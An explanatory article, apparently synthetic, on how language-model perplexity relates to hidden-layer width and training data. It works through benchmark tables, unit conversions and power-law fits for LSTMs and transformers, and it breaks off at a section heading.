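# Extrapolating language-model perplexity from hidden-layer size and training data

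## What perplexity, hidden-layer size and training data measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text, given the words so far. Perplexity is the usual measure of how good those probabilities are. It is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually follow, and it falls fairly regularly as researchers make neural networks wider and train them on more text. People have therefore extrapolated it by fitting a curve to published results and extending it past the largest model in the data. They use the curve to estimate how wide a model would have to be, or how many years it would take, to predict text as well as a person does.

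Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate next-word prediction with the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Likely continuations include "blue", "green" and "clear", but not "refrigerator". A model needs some grammar and some knowledge of ponds to get that right. Jurafsky and Martin also point out that developers build today's large language models mainly by training them on this task. Those models mostly predict tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, but the older results that matter for extrapolating from hidden-layer size use whole words.

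### Loss and perplexity

A model might give the four words in "The dog barked loudly" the probabilities below, each conditional on the words before it. These probabilities are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/10 | 2.303 |
| dog | 1/50 | 3.912 |
| barked | 1/5 | 1.609 |
| loudly | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The right-hand column adds up to 9.210. Dividing by four gives the cross-entropy loss, 2.303 nats per word. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is 0.693 nats.) Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and e to the power 2.303 is 10. For a text of N words:

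loss L = −(1/N) × [ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2) + … + ln p(word N)]

perplexity = e^L

Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result. The probability of the whole sentence is 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 10,000, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) describes perplexity as the geometric average of the inverse probabilities, and notes that a model which spreads its probability equally over 100 words has a perplexity of 100. So the model in the example is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words at every step.

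Two models with the same vocabulary can have different perplexities on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language with three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and a test text that runs "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, while one that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. A single bad prediction can also raise perplexity sharply in a short text. In the earlier four-word sentence, perplexity would have been about 32 if the first model had given "dog" a probability of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50.

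Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so subtracting a fixed amount from the loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor. A drop of 0.1 nats multiplies it by 0.905, which takes one model from 100 to 90.5 and another from 20 to 18.1. Both models have improved equally in loss, though the first model's perplexity fell by 9.5 points and the second's by only 1.9. Halving perplexity always requires reducing the loss by one bit. Goodman remarks in a footnote that perplexity reductions are probably the more common way to report progress because a 20% cut in perplexity sounds much better than 0.32 bits. Plotting perplexity on a logarithmic axis, or plotting the loss itself, is more useful for forecasting because a steady rate of improvement appears to slow down on an ordinary perplexity axis.

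Two perplexities are only comparable if the models predict the same units from the same vocabulary. The Gradient's 2019 explainer *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* notes that a model predicting characters can have a much lower perplexity than one predicting words without being the better model, because there are far fewer characters to choose from. Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model can use, since more context generally makes the next word easier to predict.

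### Hidden layers and their width

A neural language model takes in words and uses one or more hidden layers to compute probabilities. A hidden layer is a list of intermediate numbers, and its size, or width, is the length of that list.

*RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the simplest version for text, the recurrent network, which processes one word at a time. At each step, the network looks up a vector for the current word and multiplies it by a table of learned weights. It multiplies the hidden layer from the previous word by another table, adds the two results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce the new hidden layer. A final table of weights turns the hidden layer into one score for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the average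 loss on the training text.

A recurrent network has to fit everything it retains about earlier words into its hidden layer, so intuitively a wider layer should predict better. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard neural language model before 2018, is a recurrent network with an additional memory state. At each word, it computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory to keep, how much new information to write into it and how much to pass on. The gates help the network retain information over many words.

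Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. A transformer has no running memory of this kind. It keeps a separate vector for every token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens (in a language model, only the earlier ones) into each vector, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. In the original design, each vector had 512 numbers and the inner layer of the feed-forward network had 2,048. A transformer's width normally means the size of the token vectors, which was 512 in this design.

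Width differs from depth, the number of layers, and from parameter count, the total number of learned weights. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a handy approximation for transformers of the usual proportions:

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × width²

Doubling the width therefore quadruples the parameters, while doubling the depth only doubles them. The formula leaves out the tables that hold a vector for each vocabulary token, because the trends were cleaner without them.

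Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape made little difference to its loss when the parameter count was held roughly constant. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By the formula, these have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the team corrected for such small differences. At a loss of 3 nats, however, 3% is 0.09 nats, or about 9% in perplexity. For transformers, then, width predicts loss mainly because wider models usually have more parameters, and a curve fitted to width alone becomes inaccurate if designers change the depth.

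In LSTMs with large vocabularies, hidden-layer size can vary widely while the parameter count barely changes. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained LSTMs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units, all with between 0.82 and 0.83 billion parameters. With a vocabulary of 793,471 words, and 512 numbers per word at both input and output, the word tables alone would have about 813 million weights. The recurrent layer is tiny by comparison. Anyone fitting a curve to these models has to use hidden-layer size, because their parameter counts are nearly the same.

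### Training text, test text and overfitting

The training corpus is the text from which a model learns its weights. Its size can mean the number of words in the text, counting every occurrence, or the number of words the model processes during training, which is larger when the model goes through the text more than once. Curves for "training data" usually use the first count.

Perplexity on the training corpus is a poor measure of how well a model predicts new text, because the model could reach a very low perplexity by memorizing the corpus. Researchers therefore measure perplexity on a test set that the model never trains on. They often also set aside a development set for choosing between designs, so that they do not tune the model to the test set. If test sentences leak into the training corpus, the measured perplexity will be too low.

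A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training corpus that do not carry over to other text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using Shakespeare's complete works, which contain only 884,647 words. They count which words follow each three-word sequence and generate new text from the counts. "It cannot be" has only six continuations in the corpus, and one of the generated sentences, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. Such a model would do very well on the Shakespeare it was trained on and badly on a newspaper.

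Language models can overfit even large corpora. Jozefowicz and colleagues were surprised to find that an LSTM of 2,048 units, training on some 800 million words, could get worse on held-out text if they trained it long enough. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, largely solved the problem, though perplexity could still be as much as 6 points lower on the training text than on the test text. If the network grows while the corpus stays the same, extra capacity eventually stops helping because of the limits of the data, but a plot of perplexity against width does not show that cause.

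### The One Billion Word Benchmark

Comparing models on equal terms requires a common training corpus and a common test set. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) provides both. The researchers took English text from the collection for a 2011 machine-translation workshop and removed duplicate sentences, which cut it from about 2.9 billion words to 829,250,940. The vocabulary has 793,471 entries and includes every word that occurred at least three times. A single "unknown" symbol replaced all other words. The researchers then shuffled the sentences, split them into 100 parts and held one part out. The test set is a fiftieth of that part and contains 159,658 words, 0.28% of them outside the vocabulary.

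Because the sentences are shuffled, a model can learn nothing useful from the preceding one. Kaplan and colleagues found, on a different corpus, that LSTMs matched the newer transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so a benchmark of isolated sentences leaves out much of what transformers are good at.

The main baselines of 2013 are in the table, with the loss worked out from the perplexity.

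| Model | Hidden units | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | none | 1.76 | 67.6 | 4.21 |
| Recurrent network + 9-gram features | 256 | 20 | 58.3 | 4.07 |
| Recurrent network + 9-gram features | 512 | 20 | 54.5 | 4.00 |
| Recurrent network + 9-gram features | 1,024 | 20 | 51.3 | 3.94 |

A 5-gram model has no hidden layer. It estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous four words in training, and smoothing moves some probability to sequences that never occurred there. The 5-gram model's perplexity of 67.6 is respectable, given that guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would score 793,471. The recurrent networks in the table were combined with a second model based on sequences of preceding words. Most of the 20 billion parameters must belong to that second model, since the total stays the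 same while the recurrent layer quadruples in width. Chelba and colleagues also took a weighted average of several models' predictions and reached a perplexity of 43.8. They describe this as a 35% reduction in perplexity from the 5-gram baseline, or about 10% in cross-entropy, so the apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on the unit.

By 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues had lowered the best single-model perplexity to 30.0 with a large LSTM. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in nearly all large language models, but Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook still presents perplexity as the standard way to score a language model without reference to any particular application.

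### Power laws, and the task

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, it is a straight line. The one that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to transformers with ample training data is

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

which gives a loss of 2.83 nats at 100 million parameters and 2.38 at one billion. Ten times the parameters multiply the loss by 0.84, and doubling them multiplies it by 0.95. Going up another factor of ten gives 1.99 nats, but the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so this last number is an extrapolation. The small exponent makes progress expensive: to halve the loss, the formula requires roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. In perplexity the same three losses are 16.9, 10.8 and 7.3. The first step multiplies perplexity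 by 0.635 and the second by 0.683, so a power law in loss is not also a power law in perplexity, and a forecaster has to decide which of the two to draw as a straight line.

More recent treatments keep the basic shape and add a constant, the loss floor, which the curve never falls below. No theorem guarantees that the trend continues beyond the measured range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends treating the law as a local empirical model and cautions that slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

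Extrapolating perplexity means fitting a curve to small models, reading off the value for a larger one, and working out what that value means. The 2013 table allows a crude attempt. Going from 256 to 512 hidden units multiplied perplexity by 0.935, and going from 512 to 1,024 multiplied it by 0.941. If each further doubling multiplies it by 0.94, a network with 2,048 units should reach about 48 and one with 4,096 about 45. Both estimates rest on only three points from one family of models, and the slightly smaller improvement from the second doubling could be noise or an early sign that gains shrink with size. Even if 45 were exactly right, it would not show how a person would score on the same shuffled sentences, or whether a model at 45 can do anything useful that a model at 51 cannot.

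## Choosing published results that can share one curve

Extrapolating from the 2013 networks gives a perplexity of about 48 for a recurrent network with 2,048 hidden units. Jozefowicz and colleagues list two results at that width on the same benchmark. A plain recurrent network that another team published in 2015 scored 68.3, and one of their own LSTMs scored 43.7. Neither result can test the forecast, because the 2013 networks ran alongside a large second model based on word sequences and these two did not. The switch from plain recurrent units to an LSTM probably explains only a small part of the gap between the two results, since it lowered perplexity by only about 5 points in Jozefowicz and colleagues' experiments. The rest presumably comes from differences in how the two teams designed and trained their networks, which a graph of perplexity against width would not show.

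Two results belong on the same curve only if they match in test text, vocabulary, unit, context length, training data and tuning quality.

### Test text and vocabulary

Perplexity often varies more between texts than between good models. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report that the largest version of GPT-2, a transformer trained on web pages, scored 17.5 on one set of Wikipedia articles and 35.8 on a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Perplexity can also vary widely between texts of the same kind. In *Paloma*, a benchmark covering 546 varieties of English text and code, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) report a model with a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it. They caution that such gaps can come from how the compilers processed the text rather than from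 how scientists write.

The vocabulary matters because it determines which words count as unknown. Suppose that 5% of the words in a test are rare and cost a model 12 nats each. If a smaller vocabulary turns them all into the unknown symbol, and the model gives that symbol a probability of 1 in 20, each now costs 3 nats. The average loss falls by 0.45 nats and perplexity falls by 36%, although the model has not become any better at predicting words. (These numbers are made up, but vocabularies do differ this much: the usual version of the *Wall Street Journal* test, the Penn Treebank, has 10,000 words, while the One Billion Word Benchmark has nearly 800,000.)

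A model that spells words out wastes some probability on strings that are not in the vocabulary. Jozefowicz and colleagues built an LSTM that predicts each word letter by letter, and its perplexity was 49.0. When they ruled out every string outside the vocabulary, which takes a lot of computation, the perplexity fell to 47.9.

### Converting between units

Models that predict pieces of words need a conversion before they can share a graph with models that predict whole words. The logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole text's probability, so only the number to divide by changes:

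per-word perplexity = exp(loss per token × tokens per word)

A model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 12.2 per token. If its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces 1.2 tokens per word, the loss is 3.0 nats per word and the perplexity is 20.1 per word. A word-level model with a perplexity of 18 is therefore better than this model per word, although it looks worse if 18 is compared with 12.2.

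The ratio of tokens to words has to be measured on the test text itself, because small errors in it cause larger errors in perplexity. At 1.3 tokens per word, the same model would have a perplexity of 25.8. The Gradient gives the equivalent formula for characters, which the researcher Alex Graves used on text averaging 5.6 characters per word. Per-word perplexity is 2^(5.6 × bits per character), so 1 bit per character corresponds to 48.5 per word, and 1.1 bits to 71.5. The results also have to define a word the same way. Jozefowicz and colleagues, for instance, count the end of each sentence as a word to predict.

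Words are an awkward unit for computer code and for languages written without spaces between words, so researchers now often use bits per byte. Computers store text in bytes, and in the common UTF-8 encoding an unaccented English letter takes one byte.

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss per token ÷ ln 2

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) counted 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte in *The Pile*, an 825-gibibyte collection of English text. At that ratio, a loss of 2.5 nats per token is 1.06 bits per byte.

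Sources disagree about how neutral bits per byte is. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats it as directly comparable across tokenizers, because the number of bytes depends only on the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, object that it favors some tokenizers even before training. They considered untrained models that spread probability evenly over their vocabularies. With a larger vocabulary, the text needs fewer tokens per byte, but each token takes more bits to encode, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, these models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

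Bits per byte is a fair measure of how well a tokenizer and a model predict together, because two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score. But someone fitting a curve to width wants to isolate the effect of width, and changing the tokenizer between two points can also change the score. Magnusson and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the vocabulary fixed and using bits per byte only where that is impossible, as with ready-made models. It is also best to stay within one language, because the same content can take up different numbers of bytes in different scripts (*Apples to Apples*, 2026).

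### Context, training data and tuning

Researchers differ in how much preceding text they give a model, which affects its perplexity. Gao and colleagues scored each document separately, although joining documents into one long stream was common. Magnusson and colleagues also split documents that exceed a model's maximum length, so the model scores the first words of each piece without seeing the text that came before. The One Billion Word Benchmark largely avoids these differences because its sentences are shuffled.

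Models also need the same training corpus if the curve is to show the effect of width, partly because training and test text can overlap. Radford and colleagues found that 13.2% of the eight-word sequences in the One Billion Word test set also occur in the benchmark's training text, but only 3.75% occur in the web pages used to train GPT-2. Models trained on the benchmark all share an advantage that a model trained elsewhere mostly lacks, though a wider network may benefit more from it.

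Tuning is the hardest condition to check from a published table. Jozefowicz and colleagues' LSTM with 2,048 units had a perplexity of 47.5 after five passes through the training text, 45 after ten and 43.7 after fifty. Their fully trained LSTM with 1,024 units reached 48.2. If they had stopped the wider network after five passes, doubling the width would have seemed to be worth 0.7 points instead of 4.5. The shortcut they used to avoid computing scores for the whole vocabulary during training mattered too: with a different one, the 2,048-unit network only reached 46.1. (Dropout, which varies within the 2016 table, causes similar trouble.)

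Results from a single team that trained every model in the same way are the safest to fit with one curve. Magnusson and colleagues advise comparing partly trained models at the same fraction of their planned runs, because loss often improves late in training when the weight updates get smaller.

### GPT-2 on the One Billion Word Benchmark

The GPT-2 results show what can go wrong when the training data differ. Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on the benchmark without training any of them on the benchmark's data, and converted the scores to perplexity per word. The table lists these perplexities beside those of three of the 2016 LSTMs.

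| Model | Width | Trained on the benchmark | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 768 | no | 75.2 |
| GPT-2, 345 million | 1,024 | no | 55.7 |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 1,280 | no | 44.6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 1,600 | no | 42.2 |
| LSTM | 1,024 | yes | 48.2 |
| LSTM | 2,048 | yes | 43.7 |
| LSTM, two layers | 8,192 | yes | 30.6 |

The largest GPT-2 would sit close to a curve through the LSTMs, which would make transformers and LSTMs of equal width look about equally good at prediction. Its perplexity is also far above the best LSTM's, and further above the record at the time, 21.8. Yet it set new records on seven of the eight language-modeling datasets the team tested it on, again without training on them.

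Radford and colleagues think GPT-2 probably did poorly on the One Billion Word Benchmark for two reasons. The benchmark has the largest training corpus of the eight, so models trained on it have learned from a lot of exactly this kind of text. Its preprocessing is also among the most destructive, and the shuffling removes the long-range structure that GPT-2 could have used. Standardized benchmark texts also contain oddities such as detached punctuation and the written-out unknown symbol, which appeared only 26 times in GPT-2's 40 billion bytes of training text. The team used reversible clean-up programs to remove as many of these as possible, which lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points across the datasets.

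A score of 42 is weak evidence about how well GPT-2 predicts English in general. The four GPT-2 scores could still share their own curve, which would describe how well web-trained models predict shuffled news sentences. But that curve would not isolate the effect of width, because the number of layers also rises from 12 to 48 as width increases.

### Models that learn from the test text

Some published scores come from models that keep adapting during the test. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of doing this, dynamic evaluation and the neural cache. The cache stores the hidden layer at each point in the test text, along with the word that came next. When the current hidden layer resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of the word stored with it. For example, the model gives a higher probability to a name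 that has just appeared in an article.

Dynamic evaluation changes the model's weights instead. Krause and colleagues split the test text into five-word segments. After the model has been scored on a segment, a small training step adjusts its weights before it predicts the next one. Another term gradually pulls the weights back toward their original values, so recent text counts most.

Dynamic evaluation and caches can lower perplexity considerably without extra width. On WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, dynamic evaluation lowered a well-tuned LSTM's perplexity from 66.1 to 44.3, and a cache lowered that of an earlier version of the same design from 65.8 to 52.0. The first improvement is 0.40 nats, about twice what Jozefowicz and colleagues gained on their own benchmark by going from 512 to 2,048 hidden units. Dynamic evaluation helped less on the Penn Treebank, where it lowered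 the LSTM's perplexity from 57.7 to 51.1. WikiText-2 has more repetition to exploit because it keeps its articles in order. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applies the method to transformers.

Some models keep learning from the test text while being scored. This is fair, since the model predicts every word before learning from it, but the score then reflects what the model learned during the test as well as in training. How much it learns during the test depends on how repetitive the text is. A curve of perplexity against hidden-layer size should leave such scores out or plot them separately. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), a list of published Penn Treebank results, excludes them for this reason. It does mix single models with ensembles, so a forecaster would have to separate those by hand.

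### Plotting only the records

Record scores are the easiest to find, because researchers advertise them. The results table in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, lists only scores that beat the previous best, so it omits the One Billion Word result, which appears in the full paper. Somebody collecting data only from announcements would miss it.

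A curve fitted only to record results is biased because it leaves out wide models that did poorly, and because the remaining scores partly reflect lucky choices of settings. Each new record also benefits from improvements in method since the last one. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, the best single-model perplexity fell from 51.3 with 1,024 hidden units in 2013 to 30.0 with 8,192 in 2016. If width explained the whole drop, each doubling would multiply perplexity by 0.84. The 2016 LSTMs with 1,024 and 2,048 units, which came from one team and shared a design, show a smaller effect, with a factor of 0.91.

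The bias can reverse the apparent effect of size. In the Penn Treebank list, a 2014 LSTM with 66 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4, better than the 82.7 achieved by the same team's 20-million-parameter version. By 2018, better design and training had brought an LSTM with 24 million parameters down to 57.3. A line through the best LSTM of each year would make smaller models appear to predict better. It makes more sense to use all the results from each controlled experiment, including the bad ones, and to keep record scores for studying progress over time.

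### What outsiders can fit in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can plot recent models mostly when the developer releases the weights, because they can then look up the width and compute the loss on any text. *zip2zip* (2025), which proposes a way of adapting tokenizers while a model runs, includes measurements of this kind for two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. On a collection of multilingual web pages, the model with 4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 1.88 per byte and the one with 14 billion had 1.82, or 0.91 and 0.86 bits per byte. Some further fine-tuning raised the larger model's perplexity to 1.86, most of the way back to the smaller model's. It therefore matters a great deal whether a released model has had additional training since its main training run.

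Corpus size is harder to establish. Developers who release weights often state how many tokens they trained on but don't publish the text, so outsiders cannot check the text for overlap with a test set. The Allen Institute for AI is more open with its OLMo models, so *Byte Language Models* (2026) could reuse OLMo 3's validation set of 18,523 documents from web pages, books, academic papers, code and other sources.

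Developers of the leading closed models generally publish task scores but not loss, width or corpus size. Guessing the missing values is risky. Gao and colleagues fitted a line to four GPT-3 models that they could query only through OpenAI's paid service and whose sizes OpenAI had not disclosed. They assumed sizes of 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If the smallest had been a third of its assumed size, the same scores would have produced a noticeably flatter line.

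An outsider can fit loss against width within a family of released models if the developer trained them all the same way and the test text is the same for each. Fitting loss against corpus size requires similar models trained on different, known amounts of text, which few developers release. For closed models, an outsider usually has no reliable figure for width or corpus size.

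## Fitting perplexity against hidden-layer size

Jozefowicz and colleagues trained LSTMs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 hidden units on the One Billion Word Benchmark. These three models nearly meet the conditions for sharing a curve, because they have the same training text, the same vocabulary and largely the same settings. A forecaster can fit a curve to them and check it against wider LSTMs from the same study. The models are long out of date, but the table is small enough to work through by hand.

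| Hidden units | Layers | Projection | Dropout | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 512 | 10% | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 512 | 10% | 0.82 | 48.2 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 512 | 10% | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 2,048 | none | 3.3 | 37.9 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 2,048 | 50% | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 1,024 | probably 25% | 1.8 | 30.6 |

The projection is a list of numbers, usually shorter than the hidden layer, that the network computes from its hidden units after each word. Only the projection goes to the next step and to the table that scores the vocabulary, while the memory state keeps its full width. The dropout rates for the three narrow networks and the two-layer one come from a general rule in Jozefowicz and colleagues' text, which sets dropout at 10% for networks of up to 4,096 units and 25% for larger ones.

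### The fit

Written with logarithms, a power law in perplexity is:

ln(perplexity) = a − b × ln(width)

The natural logarithms of the three perplexities are 3.991, 3.875 and 3.777. Because each width is double the one before, the least-squares slope depends only on the two outer points:

b = (3.991 − 3.777) ÷ (ln 2,048 − ln 512) = 0.2135 ÷ 1.386 = 0.154

The line has to pass through the average of the three points, which gives a = 4.949, or

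perplexity = 141 × width^(−0.154)

On the fitted line, each doubling of the width multiplies perplexity by 0.90. The line gives 53.9, 48.5 and 43.6 for the three networks, all within 0.6% of the measured scores. This close fit is weak evidence for the line, because a line with two adjustable numbers will pass close to almost any three points that fall steadily. Measured perplexity fell by 10.9% with the first doubling and 9.3% with the second, so a curve that gradually flattens would also fit, as it would for the 2013 networks, and would give a higher perplexity for wider networks.

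Extending the fitted line by two more doublings, to 8,192 units, gives a perplexity of 35.2. At that width, Jozefowicz and colleagues measured 37.9 without dropout, which is 8% worse than the line, and 32.2 with dropout, which is 9% better.

A forecaster who had seen only one of them would have drawn a strong conclusion from it. Between 2,048 and 8,192 units, the exponent is 0.10 if the wide network has no dropout and 0.22 if it does. Suppose the target is a perplexity of 20. Continuing at the slower rate from 37.9, the required width is about 4 million units, and at the faster rate from 32.2 it is about 71,000. (The original line gives about 320,000.)

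### Dropout

Dropout is a form of regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training text. At each training step, it switches off a new random selection of units, say 10% of them. After training, all the units stay on. Since any unit might be off at a given step, the network cannot rely on a specific combination of units to recognize a specific sentence, and training favors patterns that many units can support. Jozefowicz and colleagues applied dropout before and after each LSTM layer, but not to the connections that carry information from one word to the next.

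At 8,192 units, dropout lowered perplexity by 15%, or 0.163 nats. On the fitted line, doubling the width gives a reduction of 0.107 nats, so dropout had the same effect as about one and a half doublings, or widening the network from 8,192 units to some 23,600.

The effect is so large because the network has about four parameters for every word of training text and goes through that text many times. Without dropout, it uses some of its extra capacity to memorize the text. Rare words seem to contribute to this. When Jozefowicz and colleagues cut the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words, the gap between training and test perplexity shrank, which they took as a sign that the full model gives rare words too much capacity.

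It isn't obvious which of the two wide networks is the proper test of the line. Neither was trained with the same recipe as the narrow ones, which apparently had 10% dropout. The better network's dropout rate is also a little unclear, because the results table lists 50% but the text recommends 25% for networks of this size. If the line is meant to describe what a careful team can achieve at each width, 32.2 is the fairer comparison, and the line predicted too high a perplexity. If it is meant to isolate the effect of width, neither result is a suitable test.

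Dropout causes less trouble in current models, which usually see most of their training text only once and so have little chance to memorize it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that in this setting, models trained without dropout had lower loss and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Dropout may still have affected older curves. Kaplan and colleagues used 10% dropout in their experiments on limited data and did not adjust the rate as they varied the size of the model and the corpus.

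### Projection and parameter count

The 8,192-unit networks in the one-layer rows also have projections four times as large as those of the narrow networks. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that a larger projection helps by itself, so both scores probably overstate the benefit of width. At 8,192 units, the line describes a network with a projection of 512, but they list no such network.

Widening the LSTM to 8,192 units while keeping the projection at 512 would have added few parameters. An LSTM has four tables of weights, one for each of its three gates and one for the new information it might store. With a projection of 512 and word vectors of 512 numbers, each hidden unit needs 4 × (512 + 512) weights in these tables and another 512 for the projection, or 4,608 in total. The narrowest network, with 512 units, therefore has 2.4 million of these weights and the one with 2,048 units has 9.4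 million, compared with 813 million in the word tables. Quadrupling the width added less than 1% to the total, and going to 8,192 units would have brought it to only about 0.85 billion. The actual 8,192-unit network has 3.3 billion parameters because its projection is larger, and the word tables grow in proportion to the projection.

Parameter count is a poor guide to perplexity in this family. Jozefowicz and colleagues compared two-layer LSTMs with 8,192 units in each layer. Replacing the input table with a small network that builds each word's vector from its letters cut the parameters from 1.8 to 1.04 billion, and perplexity improved slightly, from 30.6 to 30.0. Replacing the output table in the same way cut the total to 0.29 billion, but perplexity rose to 39.8. Adding a correction for each word, with 0.1 billion weights in all, lowered perplexity to 35.8.

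### A longer series of recurrent networks

A year earlier, Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015) trained a series of plain recurrent networks on the same benchmark in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*. Their series covers five doublings instead of two.

| Hidden units | Parameters (millions) | Training time (hours) | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16.4 | 6 | 60.8 | |
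| 256 | 32.8 | 16 | 57.3 | −5.8% |
| 512 | 65.8 | 26 | 53.2 | −7.2% |
| 1,024 | 132 | 50 | 48.9 | −8.1% |
| 2,048 | 266 | 103 | 45.2 | −7.6% |
| 4,096 | 541 | 341 | 42.4 | −6.2% |

A power law fitted to all six networks has an exponent of −0.107, so perplexity falls by about 7% each time the hidden layer doubles in size. The trend is regular enough that short extrapolations are plausible. A fit to only the networks with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units gives a perplexity of 41.6 for the 4,096-unit network, compared with a measured 42.4.

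These scores, however, come from mixing the recurrent networks' predictions with those of a 5-gram model. To save memory, Williams and colleagues limited the networks' vocabulary to 64,000 words and used the 5-gram model for the rare words. Jozefowicz and colleagues therefore list the 42.4 among the ensembles. The 5-gram model has a perplexity of 66.9 by itself and is the same in every row, so it helps the narrow networks more than the wide ones. This probably partly explains why the slope is shallower than the LSTMs' 10% per doubling, and why the smallest networks gained the least from being doubled.

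Williams and colleagues also tested networks on transcripts of TED talks, after training them on a billion words selected for similarity to the talks. A network with 8,192 units reached a perplexity of 57.5, 48% lower than a 5-gram model's. Width became more useful with more text. The network with 2,048 units stopped improving at about 4 billion words of randomly chosen text, and they suggest widening it.

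### How parameters grow with width

The parameter counts in the 2015 table almost exactly double at each step. With no projection, every hidden unit needs one weight for each of the 64,000 words at the input and another for each at the output, plus one for every hidden unit at the previous step:

parameters = 128,000 × width + width²

At 4,096 units this is 541 million, of which the squared term supplies only 17 million. In a transformer the squared term dominates, according to the approximation of 12 × layers × width². The same doubling therefore means very different things in different designs:

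| Design | Effect of doubling the width on parameters |
|---|---|
| LSTM with the projection fixed at 512 | rise of under 1% in the range of the 2016 fit |
| Plain recurrent network with 64,000 words | about 2 times |
| Transformer with a fixed number of layers, word tables excluded | 4 times |
| Transformer whose depth grows in proportion to its width | 8 times |

The LSTMs' exponent of −0.154 is for perplexity, so it is not directly comparable to the similar exponent for transformers, which is for loss. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a transformer's loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.076, or as the width to the power −0.152 when the number of layers is fixed. Doubling the width therefore lowers a loss of 3 nats by about 0.3 nats, which cuts perplexity by 26%, whereas the LSTMs gained 0.107 nats per doubling. The units differ slightly, since the transformers predict tokens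 and the LSTMs predict whole words. Still, most of the contrast is unsurprising, because doubling the width quadruples a transformer's parameters but barely changes the LSTMs' parameter count.

It is usually better to fit a transformer's loss against its parameter count than against its width, because shape matters little at a fixed parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues tested shapes from 2 layers with a width of 128 to 207 layers with a width of 768. Only models with fewer than two layers or an extreme depth-to-width ratio deviated clearly from the common trend.

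More recent work suggests that there is nevertheless a best shape, which changes with model size. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers in 152 shapes, across twelve parameter budgets between 0.3 and 50 million. The best number of layers grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46. Since parameters are proportional to depth times width squared, the best width grows only as the power 0.27, so ten times the parameters would call for 2.9 times the layers and 1.9 times the width. The models were very small and read text byte by byte, and Sun and colleagues present the exponent as a description of their own training recipe. A best shape is also compatible with the finding that other shapes are nearly as good. But if developers follow such a rule, their wider models will also be deeper, so loss plotted against width will fall faster than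 it would from width alone.

### A trend that breaks

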